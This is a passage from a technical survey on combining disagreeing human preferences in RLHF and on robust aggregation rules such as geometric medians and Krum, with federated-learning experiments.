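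Knowing which labels came from the same person helps. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of such labels to estimate how much A's lead varies between people, and add a correction for this variance to DPO. In their simulation, with three equal groups placed symmetrically, the correction brought the trained policy closer to the best one, and making it stronger than the theory recommends helped further. But applying their formula to the 70–30 case at its recommended strength moves A's fitted lead from +0.10 to about +0.17, further from the true −0.2. The correction accounts for disagreement pulling votes towards 50–50, but not for a population where many people mildly prefer one response and a few strongly prefer the other.

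The mean lead can be found exactly if every group labels every comparison. Suppose A leads B by 1 in log-odds in the larger group and trails by 3 in the smaller, and each panel has seven people from the larger group and three from the smaller. The odds of a unanimous vote for A against a unanimous vote for B are e^(7×1 − 3×3), or e^(−2), and dividing the exponent by ten gives the mean lead, −0.2. But only about one panel in 10,000 would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any loss that trains the language model directly must ignore every comparison on which the groups disagree if it is to find the best policy reliably. They suggest instead training a reward model for each group, averaging the scores and relabelling the data with the average.

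They also tested the unanimity method on Llama-3-8B, using the HH dataset relabelled by three simulated groups that preferred long, short and medium-length text. When one randomly chosen group labelled each pair, the reward model agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs and DPO agreed on 67.4%. With unanimous labels, the figures were 93.9% and 71.7%. They got these labels by redrawing the simulated votes for each pair until all three groups agreed. This kept the dataset at full size, but doing the same with real annotators would be very expensive.

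### The Borda count and duplicate answers

If pooled fitting doesn't estimate the mean reward, what does it estimate? Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, connected it to the Borda count, an old voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. When all pairs are equally common in the data, the pooled fit ranks answers by their average win rate against the other answers, which is the Borda order. Procaccia and colleagues derive a more precise relation by setting the slope of the loss to zero:

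observed win rate of x = fitted win rate of x + λr(x),

where both win rates are averages over all the answers, r(x) is the fitted reward and λ is the weight of a penalty on large rewards.

An answer's average win rate depends on which alternatives it is compared with. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one group gives three answers rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and an equally large group gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest mean reward. If the third answer makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives and the other two share the rest equally, the second answer also has the highest win rate. At 4%, the first answer has the highest win rate, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions wouldn't restore the original order.

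Shirali and colleagues found the same thing with real opinions, using group rewards estimated from Pew Research Center surveys, with political leanings as the groups. When the question was how likely people were to consider buying an electric vehicle, the Borda count ranked first an option that was only the second or third choice of every group. Changing how often each option appeared as an alternative could alter the Borda order in 306 of 1,519 questions and the top option in 136. In half of those 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to alter the order.

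Near-duplicate answers can change these proportions unintentionally. Procaccia and colleagues asked a language model to describe Paris, and simulated three kinds of annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard fit gave descriptions about romance the highest average reward. When the researchers added near-copies of some answers, descriptions about art came first. Their remedy weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data, so near-copies split a weight between them. With this weighted fit, adding the near-copies hardly changed the average rewards, and the researchers prove that a sufficiently close copy can change the fitted rewards only slightly. They chose the single Paris prompt to show the problem, so the experiment doesn't indicate how often duplicates matter. The weighted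 fit still ranks answers by a win rate, and recovers the mean reward no better than the standard fit.

### Voting axioms and linear rewards

Another way to judge a pooled fit is to check whether it has the properties that social choice theory, the study of voting rules, expects of any reasonable rule. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) considers two. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers A to B, A gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some reward function agrees with the majority on every pair, the fitted rewards give the same ranking as that function. The paper shows that for linear rewards, which are weighted sums of an answer's features, minimising the Bradley–Terry loss can violate both.

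A rule that learns from annotators' votes can still violate a preference they all share. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show how with a single annotator and a limit on the length of the weight vector. Take three answers with features a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1), and an annotator whose weights are (0.5, 1). The annotator's rewards are 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so c beats b. If the fitted weights must have length 1, the best fit is about (1.00, 0.06), which gives c a reward of −0.09 and ranks it below b. The comparisons with a involve much larger feature differences than the comparison between b and c, so they determine the direction of the weights. When several annotators disagree, this can happen without an explicit limit, because large rewards that favour one side increase the loss on the other side's votes.

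A more flexible reward function doesn't remove the problem in theory. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights. The number of answers in their polynomial construction grows with the degree, so these results don't rule out a large network fitting any particular dataset correctly. They also prove that linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality, under further assumptions, if comparisons all have the same length and point equally often in every direction of feature space, though majority consistency can still fail.

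Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measure how far the rewards must depart from linearity to satisfy both properties. Some departure may be unavoidable. If three answers have a single feature equal to 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can rank them only in increasing or decreasing order of that feature, so the middle one never comes first, even if everybody likes it best. Their method gives each answer its own adjustment and keeps the total adjustment as small as possible. Answers outside the data have no adjustments, so a second version also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. On a dataset of human deliberation, the linear part alone had 16% fewer violations than an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

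The two axioms don't deserve equal weight. Hardly anyone would defend ranking an answer above one that everybody prefers. Majority consistency is more contentious, since in the 70–30 case it requires A to win even though B has the higher mean reward. A developer who wants to maximise average welfare should expect to violate it.

### Average, majority or worst-off group

Shirali and colleagues argue for the average on the grounds that other rules aren't well defined. Comparisons determine each group's rewards only up to an added constant, so a rule for combining rewards should give the same ranking whatever the constants are. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages do this. Equal weight for each person is the natural choice, although they accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

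Reading the −0.2 as a loss of welfare assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy for the same difference in welfare. In the Bradley–Terry model, a lead measures only how consistently a person picks an answer, so someone who cares little but chooses consistently gets a larger lead than someone who cares a great deal but wavers.

Under that assumption, theorists can calculate how much average utility pooled methods may lose. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and β is the factor that converts them into Bradley–Terry rewards. When β is large, no method that learns from such comparisons can guarantee a distortion below about β/2. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy that no rival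 policy would beat in more than half of pooled comparisons, achieves this bound. RLHF and DPO have a distortion of at least about β. If training also limits drift from the starting model, their distortion can grow exponentially or without bound, depending on how developers sample the pairs.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give the exact limit for Nash learning as

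(β/2)(e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1).

This is the slope of the logistic curve at zero divided by its average slope up to β, so it measures how much votes understate the strongest preferences relative to the weakest. The 70–30 case corresponds to β = 3, where the limit is 1.66. If each group gives its less preferred answer a reward of 0, Nash learning would choose A, for an average reward of 0.7. Choosing B would give 0.9, so the actual ratio is 1.29.

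Following the majority avoids comparing the strength of different people's preferences. With two answers, the sign of the median lead matches the majority's choice, and nobody gains extra weight by feeling strongly or claiming to (incentives to misreport have their own section). With three answers, though, the median leads may be inconsistent with one another. If a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A, so no single reward function can agree with all three majorities. And a majority with a slight preference can always override a minority with a great deal at stake.

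*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) maximises the lowest expected reward of any group, minus the usual penalty on drift. Suppose the 70% group gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, and the 30% group gives A 0 and B 3. Without the penalty, the best policy answers A three quarters of the time, which gives both groups an expected reward of 0.75. The result would be the same if the smaller group were 1% of the population. This appeals to anyone worried about neglected minorities, but it would also give a tiny group of careless or malicious annotators the same power. The result also depends on any constant added to a group's rewards. Adding 10 to both of the smaller group's rewards makes the policy always answer A, and subtracting 10 makes it always answer B. The votes are identical in all three cases, so a developer has to decide what counts as zero for each group.

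Rules between the average and the minimum are possible. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF*, use the formula

(1/α) ln(average of e^(αr)),

where the average is over groups. With negative α this is the formula that Hahami and colleagues derived for uncertain rewards, and positive α moves the result from the average towards the maximum. Srewa and colleagues added a variant that gives more weight to groups with poor results so far, and trained a small Gemma model on survey answers with countries as the groups. The variant reached a fairness index of about 0.99 out of 1 on two measures of reward. The index measures only how similar the groups' rewards are, so a model that served every country equally badly would also score 1.

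### Short lists and sets of reward models

A developer can also keep several targets instead of choosing one. Robust statistics does this with list-decodable estimation, which applies when only a share α of the data, at most one half, comes from the distribution of interest. Such data could consist of 1/α separate clusters, each equally plausible as the inliers, so they can't identify a single correct centre. A list-decodable estimator therefore returns a short list of centres, at least one of which is guaranteed to be near the true mean.

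*List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) presents an algorithm that returns a list of order 1/α candidate means. If the inliers' standard deviation is at most σ in every direction, the best candidate is within a distance of order σ/√α of their mean. Up to constants, no algorithm can guarantee better. The algorithm finds a subspace of about 1/α dimensions that contains most of the error in the overall mean, then clusters the data inside it. A trusted sample of around ln(1/α) points is enough to pick the right candidate from the list.

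Small groups make the list longer. Dmitriev, Buhai and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups*, consider data with several genuine groups and outliers that may outnumber the smallest group. Suppose there are three genuine groups, the smallest has 5% of the data, and 20% of the data are outliers. The outliers could form four clusters that each look like a genuine group of 5%, so a list needs at least seven entries to be sure of including all three genuine groups. When the groups are well separated, their algorithm gets close to this minimum. Its list has k + O(ε/w) entries, where k is the number of genuine groups, ε is the share of outliers and w is the share of the smallest group.

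This method would be hard to apply to annotators. It needs a d-dimensional vector for each person, such as the weights of a personal reward function, and on the order of d/α people. For a group that makes up 10% of annotators and the 4,096-dimensional representation of LLaMA 7B, d/α is about 41,000. Most annotators also label too few comparisons to determine thousands of weights, and the noise in each person's vector would add to σ.

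In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward models, with weights that add up to 1, instead of using personal vectors. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers A and B, the total weight of the models that score A above B equals the share of annotators who prefer A. In the 70–30 case, models with 70% of the weight would score A higher. A developer could train one language model on each reward model, then show users several answers, let them pick a model, or sample a model in proportion to its weight.

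A small set of reward functions is enough, for the same reason that small opinion polls work. If we could copy the reward functions of k randomly chosen annotators, the expected squared error in the estimated share preferring either answer would be at most 1/(4k), or 0.01 for 25 annotators. In practice, Halpern and colleagues train the models one after another, each on the error left by those before it. On four datasets with several ratings per comparison, two to four models based on Llama-3-8B had a lower error than any single model that predicts a 100–0 split on every comparison. That comparison is lenient, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can represent a 70–30 split exactly. The split tends to disappear later, when training pushes the language model towards whichever answer has the higher reward.

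The models in a calibrated set need not match any real group. If people split 50–50 on A against B and also on C against D, those who prefer A may be the same people who prefer C, or the same people who prefer D, and the shares are the same either way. Calibration also ignores strength of preference, so if 30% of people care three times as much as the rest, they still get 30% of the weight.

Halpern and colleagues prove that one can remove reward functions that disagree with the population unusually often and stay roughly calibrated. The theorem is little help on contentious data. In HelpSteer2, one of the four datasets, annotators side with the majority 74% of the time on average, so even the best reward function disagrees with them in at least 26% of cases. The theorem's definition of an outlier starts from a multiple of that figure, and with a multiple of four the threshold passes 100%,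 so no reward function can count as an outlier.

If annotators have identifiers, a developer can cluster them and train a reward model for each cluster. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) did this in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, with 60 simulated raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. Accuracy rose from 46.9% with one reward model to 67.9% with three. The paper attributes the low baseline to a majority that dominates minorities, but its three groups had 20 raters each, so none was a majority. The baseline was also below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that something else was wrong with the single model.

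Brodkey and colleagues train one policy that can answer differently depending on which known, possibly overlapping groups a user belongs to. This policy gives every group nearly the same worst-case guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning.

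### A minority or noise?

A robust rule limits a minority's influence whether its preferences are genuine or not, as with the rare but valid labels. A trimmed mean of the leads in the 70–30 case shows the effect:

| Share trimmed from each end | A's lead |
|---|---|
| 0 (the mean) | −0.2 |
| 10% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.33 |
| 30% or more | 1 |

The trimming level determines which answer wins. Once it reaches the minority's share of annotators, the strength of the minority's preferences has no effect. Ordinary 10% trimming, for example, completely removes a group of 5% at one extreme.

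Asking people the same question twice provides some of the missing evidence. If choices are independent, a person gives the same answer both times in 50% of cases in the population where everyone prefers A by 0.104, and in 70% of cases in the 70–30 population, although the vote shares are identical. Asking three times would in principle be enough to work out the sizes and preferences of two groups, since there are only three unknowns: one group's share and each group's probability of choosing A. In practice, people remember their earlier answers, so their choices are not independent.

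Real annotators also often contradict themselves. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares ratings that the same person gave to very similar items. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of cases in the PRISM dataset and 36% in PluriHarms. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor. When a dataset has only one rating from each person, this inconsistency can look like disagreement between groups.

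In PluriHarms, removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, because the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as bias introduced by unstable answers. But a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select for people who give high harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

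Agreement between people is also hard to interpret. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge three answers to each of 107 prompts. Three people judged each prompt, and they could accept any number of answers. For 79% of prompts, at least two of the three judges accepted the same two or more answers, of which a single target would keep only one. However, participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have met the same criterion. Their written reasons are better evidence that a prompt can have more than one acceptable answer. For example, Malaysia's independence can be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

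Consistent answers don't prove that a group holds a different preference either. If some annotators take "helpful" to mean informative and others take it to mean comforting, both will pass every repeat test. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews and statistical checks across groups to find such differences in interpretation. A developer who finds one should rewrite the question before choosing a rule to combine the answers.

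## Medians for vectors

The central value of a set of reward functions or activations has to be a vector. The mean extends easily to vectors because it averages each coordinate separately. The median is harder to extend because vectors have no natural order, and so no middle one to pick, as *A new method for computing the projection median* points out. For example, there is no natural way to rank (1, 0) above or below (0, 1).

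For single numbers, several definitions lead to the same median. It is the middle value in order, the last value left after repeatedly deleting the smallest and largest, the point that splits the data most evenly, and the point with the smallest total distance to the data. *Multivariate Medians for Image and Shape Analysis* (Welk, 2019) describes how each definition extends to vectors, where the definitions give different medians. No known extension keeps every property of the ordinary median (Fischer, Mosler et al., *Computing the Oja Median in R*, 2016).

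One property that gets lost is independence from the choice of axes. A rule follows a rotation if rotating the data rotates the answer in the same way. It follows a rescaling if switching one coordinate from centimetres to millimetres changes only the units of that coordinate in the answer.

### One coordinate at a time

The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median of each coordinate. Consider the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (10, 10). Their mean is (2.75, 2.75), which is not near any of them. The values in each coordinate are 0, 0, 1 and 10, so the coordinate-wise median is (0.5, 0.5). Moving the last point to (1000, 1000) moves the mean to (250.25, 250.25) but does not change the median.

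The coordinate-wise median has a breakdown point of 1/2, like the median of single numbers, and takes time proportional to nd to compute for n points with d coordinates. Rescaling an axis rescales the median in the same way, but rotating the data doesn't generally rotate the median with it. The median also may not be a weighted average of the data points. For example, the points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have a coordinate-wise median of (0, 0, 0), which lies outside the triangle they form. If these were three annotators' weights for accuracy, brevity and warmth, the median would give all three qualities zero weight.

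The coordinate-wise median depends on the axes. Suppose we rotate them so that one is perpendicular to the triangle and another is parallel to the side joining the first two points. In the original coordinates, the median is now (0.5, 0.5, 0), the midpoint of that side. Aligning the axes with a different side would give that side's midpoint instead.

A coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest, which takes about nd log n operations with sorting. Rotating or rescaling the data affects it in the same way as the coordinate-wise median. With three or four points and f = 1, it equals that median, so it also gives (0, 0, 0) in the triangle example.

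### The geometric median

The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of straight-line distances to the data points. Statisticians also call it the spatial median or L1 median. The economist Alfred Weber used it in 1909 to find the best site for a distribution centre.

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, describe it as a balance of forces. Each data point pulls m towards itself with a force of 1, however far away it is, and m comes to rest where the pulls cancel:

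Σ (xᵢ − m)/‖xᵢ − m‖ = 0.

With the mean, each point instead pulls in proportion to its distance. For the geometric median, if m is exactly on a data point, that point's pull has no direction, and m stays there as long as the combined pull of the other points is at most 1.

In the four-point example, the geometric median is also (0.5, 0.5), where (0, 0) and (10, 10) pull in opposite directions along one diagonal and (1, 0) and (0, 1) do the same along the other. Moving the last point from (10, 10) to (1000, 1000) doesn't change the direction of its pull, so the median stays the same. Changing the direction does move the median, to (0.91, 0) when the last point is at (10, −10) and to (0.999, 0) when it is at (1000, −1000). In the triangle example, the three pulls balance at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is also the mean.

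The geometric median has a breakdown point of 1/2. Every point pulls on it with equal strength, so if it were very far from the inliers, their pulls would all point in nearly the same direction, and a minority of outliers couldn't cancel them. It is also unique whenever the data don't all lie on one line.

There is no general formula for it, but Endre Weiszfeld published a simple algorithm in 1937:

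1. Start from an estimate, such as the mean.
2. Measure the distance dᵢ from the estimate to each data point.
3. Average the data again, giving each point a weight of 1/dᵢ.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the estimate stops moving.

Step 3 solves the force equation for m, treating the distances as fixed. In the four-point example, the first weights are 0.26 for (0, 0), 0.31 for each of its neighbours and 0.10 for (10, 10). Both coordinates of the estimate start at 2.75 and move to 1.32, 0.74, 0.57 and then 0.52. If the outlier is at (1000, 1000) instead, they start at 250 and move to 100, 36, 13, 4.4 and then 1.7, so stopping early can leave much of the outlier's effect in place.

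Weiszfeld's algorithm divides by zero if an estimate lands on a data point. *The multivariate L1-median and associated data depth* (Vardi and Zhang, 2000) gives a version that handles this case, and each step takes about as much computation as a mean. Harold Kuhn gave a correct convergence proof for Weiszfeld's algorithm in 1972, which *The Fermat-Torricelli Problem and Weiszfeld's Algorithm in the Light of Convex Analysis* (2013) revisits. *Geometric Median in Nearly Linear Time* (Cohen et al., 2016) gives a method that is guaranteed to get within a factor of 1 + ε of the smallest possible sum of distances, in time proportional to nd log³(1/ε) for n points in d dimensions.

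When the algorithm converges, its last step gives the geometric median as a weighted average of the data, in which a point twice as far from the median has half the weight. The median therefore lies within the convex hull of the data.

Rotating the data rotates the geometric median with them, but rescaling one axis does not generally rescale the median to match. The geometric median of (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0, 0.58). If the second coordinate is in centimetres and we convert it to millimetres, the third point becomes (0, 10), but the median stays at (0, 0.58), so its second coordinate is now only 0.058 cm. When the coordinates measure unrelated quantities, Welk considers the coordinate-wise median more plausible. Dividing each coordinate by its MAD before taking the geometric median would remove the dependence on units, but the result would no longer rotate with the data.

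### The medoid and Krum

The medoid is the data point with the smallest total distance to the others, so it is useful when the central value has to be an actual answer or an actual annotator's reward function. Its breakdown point is 1/2, and it responds to rotation and rescaling as the geometric median does. Finding it by comparing every pair of points takes about n²d operations. In the four-point example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) tie for the medoid.

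Krum also picks a single data point, but it uses only the distances between near neighbours. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for combining model updates from n contributors when up to f of them may send anything. Each vector's score is the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and Krum returns the vector with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring vectors.

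Krum's guarantee requires n to be at least 2f + 3, so its breakdown point approaches 1/2 in large groups if the developer sets f high enough. If the score used too few neighbours, colluding contributors could get scores of zero by sending identical vectors. Krum takes on the order of n²(d + log n) operations. As with the medoid, rotating the data rotates the result in the same way, but rescaling one axis can change which vector is selected.

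### Rules that follow every change of axes

John Tukey's halfspace median extends the idea of an even split. The depth of a location is the smallest number of data points on either side of any straight cut through it, counting points on the cut itself. The cut is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The median is the deepest location, or the centre of gravity if several tie. In the four-point example, every line through (0.5, 0.5) leaves at least one end of each diagonal on each side, so the depth there is 2. Every other location has a depth of 1 or 0. (Welk's drawing of a four-sided case marks the whole quadrilateral as the median, which doesn't fit this definition.)

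Tukey's median rotates and rescales with the data, because neither change affects which points lie on which side of a cut. Fischer and colleagues list its breakdown point as 1/(d+1), while *Finite sample breakdown point of Tukey's halfspace median* (2016) gives 1/3 for large samples. The figure of 1/(d+1) holds for data of any shape. Some location always has a depth of at least n/(d+1), and the depth of a location far from all the inliers can't exceed the number of outliers, so fewer than n/(d+1) outliers can't move the median far from the inliers. The figure of 1/3 applies when the inliers are symmetric about a centre. Any cut through the centre then has half of the inliers on each side, so moving the median that far takes at least half as many outliers as inliers, which is a third of all the points.

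It takes too long to compute in high dimensions. Welk cites an algorithm whose expected running time is of order n log n + n^(d−1), which for 100 points in ten dimensions is about 10¹⁸ steps. The Oja median, which minimises the total volume of the simplices (triangles in two dimensions) that a location forms with the data, also follows every change of axes. But in the plane, two added outliers can move it arbitrarily far, however many inliers there are.

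The minimum covariance determinant (MCD), which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in the 1980s, uses the mean of the most compact part of the data as the central value. Among all subsets of h points, with h at least about n/2, it selects the one whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant measures the squared volume of the cloud of points. In the four-point example with h = 3, it is proportional to the squared area of the triangle that the three points form. The three points near the origin form a triangle with an area of 0.5, and the other three triangles have areas of 5, 5 and 9.5. The MCD therefore leaves out (10, 10) and returns (0.33, 0.33).

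There are too many subsets to check when n is large, so the usual algorithm starts from many small random subsets. For each one, it computes the mean and covariance, measures every point's Mahalanobis distance from that mean (the distance in units of the spread in that direction), keeps the h closest points as the new subset and repeats. The determinant of the covariance never rises from one subset of h points to the next, and each step takes about nd² + d³ operations. The breakdown point is close to 1/2 if h is about n/2 and n is much larger than d.

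| Rule | Breakdown point | Approximate cost | Follows rotations | Follows rescaling of one axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 1/2 | nd | No | Yes |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | Share cut from each end | nd log n | No | Yes |
| Geometric median | 1/2 | nd per step | Yes | No |
| Medoid | 1/2 | n²d | Yes | No |
| Krum | Almost 1/2 | n²(d + log n) | Yes | No |
| Tukey's median | 1/3 if symmetric, at least 1/(d+1) | n^(d−1) | Yes | Yes |
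| MCD | Up to 1/2 | nd² + d³ per step | Yes | Yes |

A later section explains how the errors of these rules grow with the number of dimensions.

### Fewer points than dimensions

Any n points lie in a flat space of at most n − 1 dimensions, as three points lie in a plane, and their variance is zero in every direction perpendicular to that space. If the vectors have d dimensions and n is no larger than d, the covariance matrix therefore has a determinant of zero and no inverse. The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) estimator needs subsets of more than d points, because the determinant of any smaller subset is zero, with or without outliers.

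An attractive repair makes the geometric median follow every change of axes. It rescales the data so that their covariance matrix is the identity, finds the geometric median and transforms it back. Welk notes that this median, too, is undefined when the data lie in a flat subspace. *Bayesian Inference on Multivariate Medians and Quantiles* (2019) uses a variant that requires more than d + 1 points in d dimensions.

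With exactly d + 1 points, the matrix usually has an inverse, but it still can't identify outliers because every point is then the same Mahalanobis distance from the mean, (n − 1)/√n. This is the maximum possible distance, the same limit that made the outlier test fail for five scores.

Suppose a rule follows all rotations, shifts and rescalings of the data and ignores the order of the points. If there are at most d + 1 points, with no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on, the rule must return the mean, whatever algorithm computes it. This is because some combination of these changes swaps any two of the points and leaves the others in place, and only the mean stays the same under every swap. In the triangle example, every location in the triangle has a depth of 1, so Tukey's median is the triangle's centre of gravity. This is the mean of the three corners, and one outlier can move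 it anywhere.

For the 4,096-dimensional representation of LLaMA 7B, a rule whose result transforms with the data under every change of axes can differ from the mean only with at least 4,098 points. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix makes it invertible with fewer points, but the result again depends on the units of each coordinate.

### Combining model updates when contributors differ

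Most of the practical evidence on these rules comes from federated learning, where each contributor trains a copy of a model on private data and a server combines the resulting parameter changes into one update. There are usually far more parameters than contributors. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, 2026), for example, combines four vectors of 30,018 entries each. Covariance-based rules are therefore no use on the raw updates, and experiments mostly compare coordinate-wise rules, geometric medians and Krum.

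Blanchard and colleagues prove that no fixed weighted sum of updates can tolerate even one malicious contributor. A contributor who knows the other updates can choose a vector that produces any total they like. The robust rules prevent this, but they can do worse than the mean when all contributors are honest and their data differ.

Two recent papers measured performance without an attack. *SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) divided CIFAR-10, a set of photos in ten classes, so unevenly that some of the 100 contributors had only a few classes. Ten contributors took part in each round. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) used real medical data from six skin clinics and, separately, from cancer patients in six regions. The table gives, in per cent, average accuracy over the training rounds for the photos, balanced accuracy for the skin images, and the share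 of patient pairs whose survival the model ranked correctly for the cancer data.

| Rule | Photos | Skin images | Cancer survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Not reported | 49.6 | 82.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 48.0 | 44.3 | 79.2 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 55.2 | 46.5 | 80.5 |
| Geometric median | 57.8 | 44.2 | 79.7 |
| Krum | 26.8 | 23.2 | 69.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 51.7 | 48.0 | 81.2 |

Krum is by far the worst in all three columns. It uses a single contributor's update each round, so it loses the benefit of averaging, and that contributor may have unusual data. On the cancer data, Krum chose the smallest region, with 40 patients, in about 73% of rounds. The other robust rules scored 1 to 5 points lower than the mean on the medical data. In a third federation, of four heart clinics, the coordinate-wise median scored 72.8%, against 70.9% for the mean.

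Krum is faster than either median when there are few contributors. With ten vectors of about 10,000 entries, Tripathi and colleagues measured 7 milliseconds per round for Krum, 29 for the coordinate-wise median and 76 for the geometric median.

*Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) reports results that seem at first to contradict these, but its "Krum" is Multi-Krum, set to average 12 updates, exactly the number of honest contributors. The experiment used CIFAR-10 with a milder imbalance, and 8 of the 20 contributors reversed their updates and multiplied them by four. Accuracy was 10% with the mean, the same as guessing, 64% with the coordinate-wise median and with the trimmed mean, 78% with the geometric median and 88% with Multi-Krum. The paper's own method, which estimates each contributor's probability of being honest and weights the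 updates accordingly, also reached 88%, without requiring the number of honest contributors as an input.

The medians lost accuracy even though the attackers were a minority, because honest updates vary. If every honest contributor had sent the same vector, both medians would have returned it exactly. With Gaussian variation and all the attackers on one side, 40% contamination moves the median of single numbers by 0.97 standard deviations, as calculated earlier. The coordinate-wise median can shift this much in many coordinates at once.

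Measuring accuracy can also miss a successful attack. Karakulev and colleagues tested a backdoor, in which malicious contributors train the model to misclassify images that contain a small trigger pattern. With 40% of contributors malicious, the backdoor worked on at least 96% of images with the trigger under the trimmed mean and both medians, and on 8% under Multi-Krum. Accuracy on ordinary images was 91% or 92% in every case.

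#### Which contributors lose influence

Robust rules reduce the influence of the contributor with the most unusual update, who may not be the smallest contributor. Weiszfeld's algorithm for the geometric median, for example, weights each update in inverse proportion to its distance from the centre. The clinic with the most unusual update was the smallest one on the heart data, with 30 patients in training, but the largest one on the skin data, with 53.4% of the images. On the skin data, the geometric median gave the largest clinic 0.43 times an equal share of the influence and the smallest clinic more than 1.5 times. Accuracy at the smallest clinic rose from 76.6% to 91.3%, but accuracy over all the clinics fell.

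Weighting contributors by the size of their datasets can let one of them control the result. The largest skin clinic has 0.534 of the total weight, more than the other five combined, so the weighted geometric median is that clinic's update. The weighted coordinate-wise median has the same problem. When Malkani made this clinic malicious, the attack caused a loss of 25.1 points with the weighted coordinate-wise median and 3.8 with the unweighted one, not counting the loss from missing the clinic's honest data. On the cancer data, stopping Weiszfeld's algorithm after ten iterations let the two largest regions control the weighted geometric median with just under half of the total weight, which they could not do at convergence.

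A subtle attack can do more damage when updates are combined with a median than with the mean. Malkani had one heart clinic send updates one standard deviation from the honest average in every coordinate. The lowest accuracy among the honest clinics fell by 9.5 points with the coordinate-wise median and by 0.3 with the mean. This agrees with the earlier calculation that outliers one standard deviation out move a median further than they move the mean.

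Mitra and colleagues report that Krum was the only rule they tested that withstood an attack by two of four contributors. This result is outside Krum's guarantee, which for f = 1 requires at least five contributors, and it may depend on how the attackers behaved. Each attacker multiplied its own honest update by −10. If both honest contributors send g and both attackers send −10g, the mean is −4.5g. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean average the two middle values and also give −4.5g, so they offer no protection. In the experiment the attackers' updates weren't identical, and multiplying them by −10 made the squared distance between them 100 times larger, which gave each attacker a poor Krum score. If they had sent identical vectors, each would have scored zero and Krum would have chosen one of them.

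Malkani's best overall results came from centred clipping, which is close to a vector version of Huber's estimator. It measures each contributor's deviation from a reference point, shortens any deviation longer than a radius τ to that length, and moves the reference point by the average of the results. Without attackers, centred clipping stayed within 0.2 points of the mean on the skin and cancer data and beat the mean by 2.5 points on the heart data. When the largest clinic attacked, centred clipping lost at most 2.9 points on the heart and skin data, not counting the loss of that clinic's honest data. On the cancer data it lost 8.7 points, compared with 3.6 for the coordinate-wise median. Malkani chose τ separately for each dataset using validation data. None of these four papers trains a language model or a reward model, so they give only indirect evidence about combining reward models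 from different groups of annotators.

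## Incentives to misreport preferences

Annotators may also give false answers to move the trained model closer to what they want. A rule for combining answers is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the others report. A robust rule limits how far one report can move the result, but an annotator may still benefit from misreporting.

### Five people and one number

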